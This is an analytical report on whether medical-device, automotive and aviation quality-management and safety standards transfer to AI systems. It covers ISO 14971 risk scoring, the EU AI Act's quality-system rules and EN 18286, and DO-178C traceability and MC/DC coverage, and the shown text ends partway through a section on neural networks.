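# Quality management for AI systems: what transfers from medical-device, automotive and aviation safety

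## What do quality management and functional safety regimes do?

Industries use quality management and functional safety to keep their products dependable and stop them from hurting people. Quality management controls how an organisation works, including who may approve a design, what records staff keep and what happens after a complaint. Functional safety is the part of a product's safety that depends on electrical, electronic and software systems doing their job correctly, including when something in them fails. Makers of medical devices, cars and aircraft practise both, along with product risk management and software assurance. Many of the rules are standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and regulators give some of them legal weight.

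Legislators and AI companies now borrow from these rules, which engineers wrote for products whose behaviour is specified in advance. A trained model's behaviour comes from data, so the rules may not work for AI. Judging whether they do requires knowing what each practice does in its home industry and what its drafters assumed.

### Four layers of control

An electric heating pad, the kind people buy for a sore back, is simple enough to show all four practices at work.

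A quality management system (QMS) is the set of documented procedures, responsibilities and records an organisation uses to control how it designs, makes and supports a product. ISO 9001 is the general standard for such systems. More than a million organisations in 189 countries use it, according to *ISO 9001:2026*, an overview from the American National Standards Institute. The newest edition came out on 16 September 2026, according to *ISO 9001 Revision 2026*, a guide from the certification company DQS. The standard applies to any organisation that needs to show it can consistently meet customer and legal requirements (ISO, *Quality management systems*, 2026).

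Suppose the heating-pad factory's supplier switches to a cheaper temperature sensor. Under a QMS, someone has to check the new sensor against the purchase specification, a named person has to approve the change, and the records have to show which pads contain the new sensor. If customers later report burns, the firm can find those pads. But ISO 9001 doesn't limit how hot a pad may get, and a firm can meet the standard while consistently making mediocre pads. ISO 13485, the version for medical devices, puts more weight than ISO 9001 on regulation, risk management and process validation, according to ISO (2016). Under FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), it has formed the core of US device manufacturing rules since February 2026.

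Product risk management deals with the harm the pad might cause. The standard for devices is ISO 14971 (ISO, *Medical devices*, 2019). It distinguishes a hazard, which is a potential source of harm (the heat), from a hazardous situation, which exposes people to the hazard (someone asleep on a pad that is stuck at full power), and from harm, which is the injury itself (the burn). The maker lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, compares the result with criteria set beforehand, and reduces the risks that exceed them, perhaps by lowering the maximum temperature, adding a timer or printing a warning. Then it checks whether these changes have created new risks, evaluates the remaining risk, and keeps collecting information after the sale.

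If the maker chooses an automatic cut-off, the sleeper's safety depends on a circuit working at the right moment, so it falls under functional safety. The parent standard, IEC 61508, covers systems as varied as railway signalling and crane load indicators. IEC's overview of the standard (2022) divides the requirements for a safety function into what it must do and how dependably it must do it. In its pressure vessel example, a valve should open in 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and should make a rupture 150 times less likely. The dependability requirement comes with a safety integrity level, a grade of rigour that reflects how much risk the function must remove. ISO 26262 adapts this scheme to road vehicles, with its own grades from A to D.

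In a modern pad the cut-off may well be a program, and a programmer who confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit can stop it from working. Software assurance means catching such mistakes through planned, recorded work. IEC's *Medical device software* (2006), known as IEC 62304, covers planning, requirements, design, coding, testing, release and maintenance. To comply, a maker must carry out all the processes the standard lists for the software's safety class. Aircraft makers use DO-178C, published by the US body RTCA, which has a European equivalent, ED-12C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts this route as one means, "but not the only means", of showing that airborne software meets the airworthiness rules. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) takes the same position for Europe, and any alternative must ensure an equivalent level of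 software safety.

Quality management governs the organisation, while risk management, functional safety and software assurance govern the product. Some of these regimes also depend on others. IEC 62304 assumes that a device maker already has a quality management system and a risk process that follows ISO 14971, and its software rules are written to fit inside both. A firm can, however, apply ISO 14971 without a quality management system.

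In practice, a single standard can cover both the organisation and the product. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary volume of ISO 26262, describes some of the standard's requirements as technical and others as ways to demonstrate an organisation's capability. It also distinguishes an audit, which examines a process, from an assessment, which examines whether the part or system achieves the standard's objectives. A company with orderly procedures can pass the audit without showing that its product meets those objectives.

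None of the general standards settles how safe is safe enough. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the level. IEC 61508 defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and ties tolerable risk to the current values of society. In *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, the safety researcher Peter Ladkin (2008) pointed out that German roads were safe by this definition, as were every other country's, because people kept driving even though more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads. His objection is sound. The standards, and any AI rules that borrow their method, provide a way to reach a target, but a legislator, a regulator or the manufacturer has to choose the target.

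### Random and systematic faults

A random fault occurs when a part wears out or breaks by chance. A systematic fault is a mistake in specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, gives examples of such conditions, including a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition, or wrong readings from a sensor.

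Engineers can measure the rate of random hardware faults by running a thousand relays until some fail, and then reduce the risk by adding a spare. If each relay fails on one demand in 1,000, and the two fail independently, both fail together on 0.001 × 0.001 of demands, or one in a million. Adding a second copy of a program does not reduce the risk from a software error, because both copies contain the same mistake and receive the same input. If one copy fails on one demand in 1,000, both fail on that same demand. ISO gives the example of two processors whose outputs a circuit compares at every cycle. The comparison detects a fault in one processor but misses a failure that affects both in exactly the same way, as an error in their shared software would.

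Every software fault is systematic, because code does not wear out. A program that gives a wrong answer today would have given the same answer on the day of release if it had received the same input in the same internal state. If a decaying memory chip corrupts the program, the fault is in the chip. Because there is no wear to measure, the standards instead set how rigorously software must be developed, requiring more review, more independent reviewers and more thorough tests as the stakes rise. According to the IEC, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random hardware failures, and the growing importance of systematic failures in complex systems led to safety integrity levels.

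The reasoning is indirect, since careful work makes mistakes less likely without showing how many remain. Some specialists prefer to use a system's operating record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) argues that sequences of successes and failures can give strong statistical support to claims about software reliability. Although software doesn't wear out, its failures in use can look random because the situations that trigger a mistake in the code arise unpredictably. The paper also finds that if the records lack detail about past failures, an assessor who tries to be cautious can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

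Some evidence of how much systematic faults matter comes from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which examined 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. IEC reproduces the breakdown. Specification accounted for 44% of the primary causes, design and implementation for 15%, installation and commissioning for 6%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and changes after commissioning for 20%. Nearly two thirds of the failures were therefore present before the equipment entered service. With only 34 incidents, the exact shares mean little (44% is about fifteen cases), but specification's lead is large enough to take seriously.

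Engineers insist on two kinds of check. Verification checks that the product meets its specification, and validation checks that the specified product serves its intended use. A heating pad that cuts off at its specified temperature passes verification even if that temperature is high enough to burn skin. Only validation can find the error. IEC 62304 leaves validation of the finished device to other standards, even when the device consists entirely of software. Ladkin observes that some engineers use the two terms in exactly the opposite senses.

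### How developers make a trained model

A trained component is a part of a product whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from written instructions. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) describes an example from medical-device manufacturing, the visual inspection of high-risk products such as stents and pacemakers. Conventional image-processing software needs a precise definition of every defect, but human inspectors rely partly on judgement that is hard to put into code. A deep-learning system avoids this problem by learning from images that experts have labelled.

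The work begins with data, here photographs marked sound or defective, some of which the developers set aside for later. The model is a mathematical function f with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which textbooks write together as θ. Given a photograph x, it returns a verdict f(x; θ). During training a computer adjusts θ in small steps to reduce the average penalty over n labelled examples,

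(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the correct label for photograph xᵢ and L grows with the size of the error. Testing follows, on the photographs that the model has not seen. If the results are good enough, the developers release the model inside a larger program that runs the camera and keeps the records. (They may also speak of a "validation set", meaning data for comparing versions during development. That has little to do with validation in the safety engineer's sense.)

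People choose the data, the penalty and the structure of the model, but nobody writes down what a scratch looks like. The rule for distinguishing a scratch from a reflection ends up spread across the parameters. The model's mistakes are still systematic, because every copy has them and the same input reproduces them. Chatbots usually pick words with some deliberate randomness, so their mistakes come and go, but that randomness is a design choice, not a result of wear.

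A trained component can also be dangerous when nothing is broken. A car's camera, processor and code may all work as designed while the model fails to recognise a pedestrian in a dark coat. Safety engineers call this a functional insufficiency, meaning that the function is not good enough for the situation. ISO 26262 addresses hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, so it does not cover this case, and the automotive industry has written further standards that do.

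Some AI models stay fixed after release. Makers periodically retrain others and issue new versions, and a few models keep updating their parameters while in use. The language models behind chatbots are mostly fixed. A conversation changes the model's input, but its parameters stay the same until the developer releases a replacement. Zanon Diaz and colleagues analyse only fixed models, because device makers must validate production software before use and again after any change. They consider a model that adapts in production to be outside current best practice.

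Standards bodies have started to adjust. BSI's *Medical device software*, a draft second edition of IEC 62304, covers health software that uses machine learning and recognises that training data has its own life cycle. But it does not cover data quality or the validation of any characteristics that emerge in the AI, which are what make a trained component different from ordinary software.

### Six assumptions behind the older regimes

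No standard lists the following assumptions, but the practices make little sense without them.

Quality management and functional safety regimes start from a product's intended use, which is the maker's statement of what the product is for, who uses it and under what conditions. ISO 14971 lists the typical elements, including the medical indication, the patients, the part of the body, the user and the environment. These can be stated briefly for a heating pad, but a general-purpose model can do many tasks and is not built for one intended use, so its maker would struggle to specify them.

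The maker derives requirements from the intended use, assuming that people can write them down and trace each one to the parts that satisfy it. Ladkin gives the example of a car, where the requirement that the wheels stay on concerns the wheels, hubs and axles, not the fuel tank or sunroof. A trained model has no obvious equivalent of these separate parts, because the parameters that help it detect pedestrians at night also help it detect everything else.

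When something goes wrong, the regimes depend on engineers finding and removing the fault. The problem-resolution process in IEC 62304 starts with a report, followed by an investigation, a controlled change and a check that the change worked. It assumes that the investigation can find a cause and that the fix won't affect the rest of the product. But retraining a model to correct one error can change its answers to other questions.

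Approval depends on the product staying the same. Automotive engineers must start any change from an approved version, called a baseline. The British study attributed a fifth of incidents to later changes, which suggests why engineers control changes so closely. A model that keeps learning in use has no fixed version to approve.

These regimes also assume that failures are rare enough, and independent enough, to count. Device makers often decide how many inspection trials to run with a formula that Zanon Diaz and colleagues quote: n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where C is the confidence they want and R the reliability they claim. For 95% confidence in 99% reliability, they need 299 trials without a miss, because a system with only 99% reliability would pass that many in a row less than 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). Multiplying the probabilities in this way requires the trials to be independent.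 Salako and Muhammad give an invented log from a car's safety monitor in which successive entries show the car 24.6, 23.9 and 23.1 metres from an object. These entries may amount to one difficult scene rather than three trials, and Salako and Muhammad treat independence between such decisions as approximate at best.

Finally, the regimes are based on the assumption that harm begins once the product is in use. The process in ISO 14971 runs from what ISO calls "initial conception" to disposal, but the risks it manages are those of using the device. A heating pad could injure a technician at most while it is being tested, whereas an AI system with access to other computers could do damage during training or testing, before anyone has approved or bought it.

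### Three verdicts

The following sections test these assumptions one practice at a time and give each practice one of three verdicts. A practice transfers if it still serves its original purpose when the product is a learning system.

- **Transfers as it is:** the same steps and the same kind of evidence still do the job. A register of which hospital runs which version of a program needs no rethinking when the program contains a model.
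- **Transfers with changes:** the job still makes sense and people can still do it, but they need different steps or different evidence. A change procedure might have to cover a new batch of training data as well as new code.
- **Fails:** a maker can follow the practice faithfully and the public gets none of the protection it was meant to give, however complete the paperwork. Reading a model's parameters line by line, as a reviewer reads code, would be such a case.

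Whether a practice transfers can depend on the AI system. It may suit a fixed model that reads X-rays but fail for a model that learns while in use, or for a general-purpose model. Being transferable does not count in favor of a practice that does little good in its original industry.

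## What have AI rules taken from medical-device quality management?

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to run a quality management system, as medical-device makers have had to do for decades. A provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) describes two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first is to have a use on a list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, education and law enforcement. The second is to be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and to need outside assessment before sale. Most diagnostic software is high-risk for the second reason.

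The Act also adopts the device industry's definition of risk almost word for word, as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The management practices it borrows suit AI fairly well. The risk process still works for injuries, but it works poorly for discrimination and loss of rights, which the Act covers and the device standards do not.

### How ISO 13485 works inside a company

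FDA issued its first manufacturing rules for devices in 1978. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 authorised design controls, which took effect in June 1997. Since 2 February 2026 the US rules have incorporated ISO 13485, and according to FDA they now specifically require risk management. If the standard conflicts with the US device statute, the statute prevails.

The US medical-device rules added design requirements late, but design is most of the work of producing software. Manufacturing a program means copying a file, so careful manufacturing can't fix a poor design.

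ISO 13485 makes a medical-device company's top managers responsible for its quality system. They must set a quality policy and measurable objectives, give a named manager authority over the system, and review complaints, audit results and corrective actions at planned intervals. Suppose a company's software checks emergency head scans for bleeding in the brain and moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's queue. If radiologists keep complaining about false alarms, the top managers must consider those complaints in their reviews and record their decisions in the minutes. These duties don't depend on how the product works, so they transfer to AI systems unchanged.

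Under design controls, the company writes a plan and then the design inputs, which are the requirements the product must meet, such as detecting 95% of bleeds in adults. The design outputs, including the code and the trained model, must be in a form that staff can check against the inputs. Engineers verify the model on scans they have set aside, and radiologists help to validate it in a working emergency department. The company keeps the results in a design file and repeats the relevant steps when it changes the design. Design controls transfer to trained models with changes. A developer can follow all of these steps, but much of the design now lies in the choice of scans and in the labels marking which ones show bleeding, so the company has to approve its data and track versions of it as carefully as it does for code.

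The labelled scans probably come from hospitals, which makes the hospitals suppliers. ISO 13485 requires a company to choose suppliers by their ability to meet its requirements, check what they deliver and re-evaluate them, and to do this more thoroughly where the risk is greater. A second panel of radiologists could relabel a sample of the scans, much as an inspector measures a sample of delivered screws.

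Supplier control is much weaker when the product is built on another company's general-purpose model. The Act requires the model's developer to give the device company the information it needs, but Khan and Saeed point out that the device company may have no contractual means of getting it and still carries the whole compliance burden. The developer can also retrain the model and change its clinical behaviour without any action by the device company. Khan and Saeed sensibly recommend making the documentation a condition of purchase, though a small device company may lack the bargaining power to do this.

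ISO 13485 requires makers to validate a production process when later inspection cannot verify the result. Sterilisation is one example, because checking whether a sealed implant is sterile would mean opening the packet and ruining it. For automated inspection equipment, Zanon Diaz and colleagues describe three stages of validation. Staff confirm that the equipment is installed correctly, including the firmware and script versions, then check that it works across its expected operating conditions, and finally show that it performs consistently in normal production. Training a model resembles sterilisation in that nobody can open the model and see whether it learned the right thing, although a training run that worked on last year's scans may not work on this year's, whereas a steriliser should do the same to every load.

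Medical-device record-keeping needs little adaptation for AI. Zanon Diaz and colleagues say the older device rules require electronic inspection records to include timestamps, the operator's identity and every change to the settings. Khan and Saeed's list for the AI Act's logging rule is similar and includes model versions, inputs, outputs and the times when a clinician overrode the software.

Nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement, are harder to handle in AI software. When a batch of stents has one, staff set the batch aside, decide whether to rework or scrap it, and look for the cause. Software has no batch to set aside, because every hospital has the same model with the same fault. And if the requirement is to detect 95% of bleeds, a model that misses one bleed in twenty meets it, so no single miss is a nonconformity. The company has to define nonconformity as a rate,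 over a stated number of scans and for stated groups of patients, or a patient could be hurt without the nonconformity procedure ever starting.

### Scoring the risk of a missed bleed

ISO 14971 splits the probability of harm into the chance that a hazardous situation arises, P₁, and the chance that it leads to harm, P₂. For the scan-reading software, the hazard is a wrong output. The hazardous situation is a patient with a bleed whose scan waits while flagged scans move ahead of it. The harm is brain damage that an earlier reading would have prevented.

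Suppose hospitals run 100,000 scans a year through the software and 5,000 of them show a bleed. At 95% detection the software misses 250. Suppose that 100 of those scans wait at least an hour longer than they would have in the old first-come order, and that 5% of patients who wait that long suffer lasting damage. Then

P₁ × P₂ = (100 / 100,000) × 0.05 = 0.00005,

or five patients a year. The company has ranked severity from 1 (inconvenience) to 5 (death), and put permanent brain damage at 4. Its criteria, which it fixed before doing the sums, allow harm at level 4 in no more than one scan in 100,000. Five is too many.

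ISO 14971 ranks risk controls in order of preference: safer design, protective measures, then warnings. The company lowers the model's alarm threshold so that the model detects 98% of bleeds and misses 100. It adds a timer that moves long-waiting scans up the queue, which cuts the share of missed bleeds with an extra hour's wait from 40% to 10%. It also warns radiologists that a scan without a flag may still show a bleed, but assumes that the warning doesn't reduce the risk. The risk that remains after these controls, called the residual risk, is (10 / 100,000) × 0.05, or one patient every two years, which meets the criterion.

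The company must now check whether the controls have created new risks, and here they have. With a lower threshold, the software might flag 11,400 of the 95,000 healthy scans instead of 4,750. Those scans also move ahead of others, and radiologists who see too many false alarms may stop trusting the flags. Finally, the company weighs the overall residual risk against the benefit to the 4,900 patients whose bleeds the software catches, and keeps checking its estimates after the sale.

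The detection rate is the weakest number in the calculation. Khan and Saeed write that imaging algorithms typically lose accuracy when the scanners, laboratories or patients differ from those in training. If detection fell from 98% to 80%, the software would miss 1,000 bleeds, and the expected harm would return to five patients a year even with the timer. For injuries, the steps of the ISO 14971 process stay the same, but the maker has to tie each probability to particular equipment and patients, and measure it again when either changes.

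### Article 17 and its standard

Article 17 of the AI Act lists what a provider's quality system must contain. Device makers would recognize most of the list, including design control, verification and validation, supplier management, records, and the handling of nonconformities. The law firm guide *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, from CMS, calls the quality system central to market access because authorities will check its records first when they have questions.

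EN 18286:2026 turns the list into working procedures. Its publishers, CEN and CENELEC (Europe's general and electrotechnical standards bodies), adopted it in July 2026. The contents page of the public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), supports a more modest claim than the one in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, that the standard "changes everything". The table below compares some of the draft's clauses with their closest counterparts in ISO 13485, with details from CMS. The draft went out for comment before adoption, so the final wording may differ.

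| Clause in the 2025 draft | Nearest part of ISO 13485 | What the draft adds |
|---|---|---|
| Management responsibility (5) | Clause 5, with the same title | Accountability for following developments in technology and law |
| Competence (7.2) | Human resources (6.2) | Skills that suit the types of data and the foreseeable misuse |
| Inception, design and development (8.3) | Design and development (7.3) | Legal duties, such as human oversight, as design inputs |
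| Supply chain (9.2) | Purchasing (7.4) | Control over suppliers of data |
| Post-market monitoring and serious incidents (9.4, 9.5) | Feedback and reports to regulators (8.2) | The Act's own reporting deadlines |
| Changes to AI systems (9.3) | Control of design changes (7.3.9) | Advance plans for systems that keep learning |
| Data management (8.5) | None | Rules for collecting, labelling, storing and disposing of data |
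| Environmental sustainability (8.6) | None | A duty to identify and reduce environmental impacts |
| Consultation on fundamental rights (Annex A) | None | Guidance on consulting the people affected |

The new material is less substantial than the headings suggest. Data management, where a trained model differs most obviously from a simple medical device, takes up less than a page, and CEN and CENELEC are leaving the detail to separate standards on datasets and bias. The annex on fundamental rights is two pages long and "informative", meaning that a company can ignore it and still comply with the standard. The mandatory text on changes to AI systems is about two pages long.

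Sources disagree about the standard's legal standing. A harmonised standard takes legal effect only when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the company meets the matching legal duties unless there is evidence to the contrary. Slides for a webinar on 21 July 2026 by BSI (2026), the British standards body, described the standard as not yet cited, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) said the citation was expected later in the year. But on 23 July, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) was already advertising the presumption.

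The citation came in October. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, lists the legal act as Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, dated 14 October. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated on 21 October, also counts one harmonised standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. BSI's July announcement was therefore premature, but EN 18286 now carries the presumption of conformity. The presumption covers only the duties listed in the standard's Annex ZA, so a company that follows EN 18286 still has to show by other means that its system is accurate and its data are suitable.

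ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, gives no such presumption. An outside body can certify that a company meets it, but the certificate covers the organisation rather than its AI systems. A bank could be certified for how it approves, staffs and reviews its AI projects, but the certificate would not show whether its loan-scoring model is any good. Zanon Diaz and colleagues expected in 2025 that the EU would harmonise ISO/IEC 42001 with the Act. CEN and CENELEC wrote a new standard instead. BSI's slides suggest this was because Article 17 calls for a compliance strategy that includes conformity assessment, the formal check before sale, and neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 includes such a strategy.

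According to CMS, EN 18286 focuses on the conformity of each AI system, so each product needs its own trail of evidence covering its requirements, tests and versions. This makes the standard more useful to a regulator than an organisation-wide certificate. But it is still a standard for procedures and, like ISO 9001, doesn't guarantee a good product.

### Quality as compliance

In the draft's introduction, quality "can be understood as compliance with all of the regulatory requirements" that the Act places on providers. ISO 9001 instead puts customer satisfaction at the centre.

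The change makes sense because the customer for hiring software is the employer, who may be satisfied with a program that unfairly rejects applicants. The applicants didn't buy the software and may never learn that it exists, so a quality system based only on customer feedback would miss them. ISO 13485 had already made part of this change by replacing customer satisfaction with meeting customer and regulatory requirements.

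But the new definition leaves out whether the product is useful. A system that reads medical scans meets the definition if it fulfils every legal duty, even if it makes no difference to any patient. The definition also doesn't say how good the product must be, because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no figure.

Other laws fall outside the definition as well. Khan and Saeed observe that a developer may be unable to lawfully deploy a technically sound medical model because it had no legal basis for processing the patients' data. Such a model could count as high quality under the draft even though it is illegal under EU privacy law. CMS describes the definition more broadly, as regulatory compliance together with the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The two versions are equivalent only if legislators chose the right requirements.

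### Harms that are not injuries

ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. The AI Act adds harm to fundamental rights, including privacy and freedom from discrimination, but keeps the standard's definition of risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm.

Two hypothetical programs each screen 10,000 qualified job applicants, half of them women. Program A wrongly rejects 10% of the men and 10% of the women, while program B wrongly rejects 20% of the women and none of the men. Both wrongly reject 1,000 people, or one applicant in ten, and each of them loses an interview. Because the severity and probability of harm are equal, a device-style risk table gives both programs the same score, even though only program B discriminates against women.

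A company can fix this by calculating the risk separately for each group. Splitting results by sex is easy enough, but splitting them by ethnicity or disability requires data that EU privacy law restricts. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to look for bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends that permission to other AI developers and to organisations that use AI. With separate figures for each group, a company can make the ISO 14971 process work for discrimination it knows how to measure.

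Other rights don't fit the scale even after this repair. A camera system that identifies everyone at a demonstration takes away their anonymity when it works perfectly, so the probability of harm is 1 without any fault. It is also unclear whether that loss should score 2 or 4 for severity. Device makers already rely on judgement when they rank pain against disability, so rights could conceivably be ranked too. But clinicians broadly agree that death is worse than a burn, and there is no comparable agreement about whether losing a job interview is worse than losing anonymity.

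Weighing risk against benefit is also harder for hiring software, because the employer gains from it while the applicant bears the errors. A patient who accepts a risky operation, by contrast, hopes to gain from it personally. The scan reader has a milder version of the hiring problem, since patients whose bleeds it misses wait longer so that others can be seen sooner. Asking the affected people would help, and the draft's rights annex describes how, but the annex is optional.

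Where no rate of violation is acceptable, risk scoring does not give enough protection, and the law has to prohibit the conduct outright. The EU AI Act does this in some cases, without using a risk table. For example, it bans selling AI systems intended to generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, a ban that the law firm Cooley says starts on 2 December 2026.

### Deadlines, devices and machinery

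The Act's quality-system duty does not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems on sale by the new dates can stay on the market unless the maker significantly changes their design.

Late standards were a main reason for the delay. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European Parliament briefing records that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the regulation's preamble, slow progress in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures also contributed.

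The same regulation treats medical devices and machinery differently. Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, the Act's high-risk rules apply alongside the product law. For those under Section B, most of the high-risk rules do not apply directly, so the requirements for AI have to come through the product law. Medical devices stayed in Section A, but machinery moved to Section B, and the Commission must now write AI-related health and safety requirements into the machinery rules.

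Device makers had wanted to move too. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, reports that their trade associations lobbied for a single set of rules and that the European Parliament proposed the transfer. Legislators rejected the transfer in the final compromise and reaffirmed that the Act applies across sectors. One argument for that outcome is that an immediate transfer would have lost requirements the Act adds to device law, which Khan and Saeed say include data governance, human oversight and logging. But the same worry applied to machinery, where legislators solved it by telling the Commission to fill the gap. The difference looks more like a political settlement than a judgement that only devices need the Act.

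This settlement may not last, because the new regulation lets the Commission lift particular AI Act requirements where a Section A product law already gives equivalent protection. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed revising device law so that it becomes the primary framework for medical AI. Until one of these changes takes effect, a maker of diagnostic software has to satisfy both regimes.

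The regulation also narrows the term "safety component", which could matter for the stent inspection systems that Zanon Diaz and colleagues studied. They inferred that such a system would count as high-risk, since it may be all that stops a defective implant from reaching a patient. The preamble now excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of quality control. A system meant to catch dangerous defects should still qualify, but the test depends on the intended purpose "as determined by the provider", which gives a maker some reason to understate its product's safety role.

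### What compliance costs

The main objection to all this is expense, especially for small companies. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, the Commission estimated added compliance costs of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. This figure is second-hand and should be treated as rough. The upper end would be about 8% of annual revenue for a company with sales of €500,000, but less than 0.1% for one with sales of €50 million. Setting up the quality system adds to the imbalance, because a company has to write the procedures and train the staff whether it sells one product or twenty.

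The usual reply is that companies can extend what they already have. CEN-CENELEC's draft does not require a separate quality system, and it gives ISO 13485 as an example of a system that could include the new requirements. Khan and Saeed reach the same conclusion from the text of the Act, and Taylor Wessing advises device makers to build the AI duties into their existing files. These legal readings don't measure cost, but they are plausible. The head-scan company already has a management review, a supplier procedure and a complaints file, so it mainly needs to add controls on data and checks for the Act's wider list of harms.

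The reply is much weaker for a start-up that sells hiring software and has no existing quality system to extend. The EU offers some relief, including simpler documentation for small and medium-sized companies, which the new regulation extends to somewhat larger ones. But the start-up's deadline falls eight months before the device maker's.

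## Can a trained model be traced to written requirements, as aircraft software must be?

The developers of an airliner's flight-control software must be able to trace any line of code to a written requirement. Nobody can do this for the parameters of a neural network, so aviation bodies are drafting rules that link requirements to training data and test results instead. So far, these drafts exclude trained models from software whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

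### How DO-178C works

Under DO-178C, engineers study the aircraft's functions and give each program a level from A to E, based on the worst effect its failure could have. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code.

| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | Code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement, every decision, and every condition within a decision |
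| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | Every statement and every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

The higher levels also require more independent checking. At level A, someone other than the author must confirm 30 of the 71 objectives, compared with 5 of 62 at level C. Regulators want catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once per billion flight hours, but DO-178C sets no failure rate for software because software faults are systematic.

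Much of the work DO-178C requires is traceability, which means keeping recorded links from each requirement to the design, code and tests that satisfy it, and back. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), the chain at level A runs from system requirements to high-level software requirements, then to low-level software requirements, and finally to source code. A low-level requirement must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information.

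For example, an airliner's ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings after touchdown to reduce lift. A system requirement might be that the spoilers extend only on landing. The high-level software requirement might be that they extend when the pilot has armed them and at least one main wheel is carrying weight. The low-level requirement would then specify the signals and how many milliseconds each must last. The resulting code might be only a few lines long.

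Tracing requirements forwards to code reveals any that nobody implemented, and tracing backwards reveals code that no requirement calls for. Zietsman says such code counts against the developer even if it works. This rule is useful because a function without a requirement probably has no test either. Traceability does not reveal whether a requirement is wrong. For example, the software that pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft before they crashed was working as specified.

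### Four tests for "A and (B or C)"

Testers write tests from the requirements. They then measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests ran. If none of the tests runs a particular line, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line has no purpose.

Level A software needs the most demanding form, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, explain that the tests must show each condition independently and correctly affecting the outcome of its decision. Suppose the spoilers extend if "A and (B or C)" is true, where A means that the pilot has armed them, B that the left wheels carry weight, and C that the right wheels do. Four tests are enough:

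| Test | A: armed | B: left wheels | C: right wheels | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Extend |
| FTF | False | True | False | Stay in |
| TFF | True | False | False | Stay in |
| TFT | True | False | True | Extend |

TTF and FTF differ only in A but give different results, which shows that A alone can change the result. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT show it for C. Testing every combination would take eight tests instead of these four. Ten conditions have 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC may need only 11 tests. NASA's software engineering handbook recommends MC/DC where running every combination is impractical.

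Full coverage does not prove that the code is right. If a programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C", the same four tests still pass and achieve full MC/DC on the wrong code. But the spoilers would extend whenever the right wheels were on the ground, even during take-off. A tester who had read the requirement would probably try the unarmed case with the right wheels down and find the mistake. Coverage is a check on the tests, and the tests are useful only because a written requirement defines the correct answers.

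*A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst and Veerhusen) describes a survey of the aviation software industry in which many developers called MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. But *An Empirical Evaluation of the MC/DC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) found that the extra tests caught important errors that ordinary functional testing had missed, although they took about 40% of the total testing time. The study covered only one program on one satellite, so the result may not hold everywhere.

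### Why coverage fails for a neural network

A typical neuron multiplies its inputs x by a set of weights w, adds a constant b, and replaces any negative result with zero:

output = max(0, w · x + b).

The weights and constants are the network's parameters. The program that runs the network repeats this calculation for every neuron in every layer, so a single photograph makes every line of the program run. The program's main decision, whether the sum is above zero, will be true for some neurons and false for others, so that photograph probably achieves MC/DC too. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that one randomly chosen input could exercise 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons.

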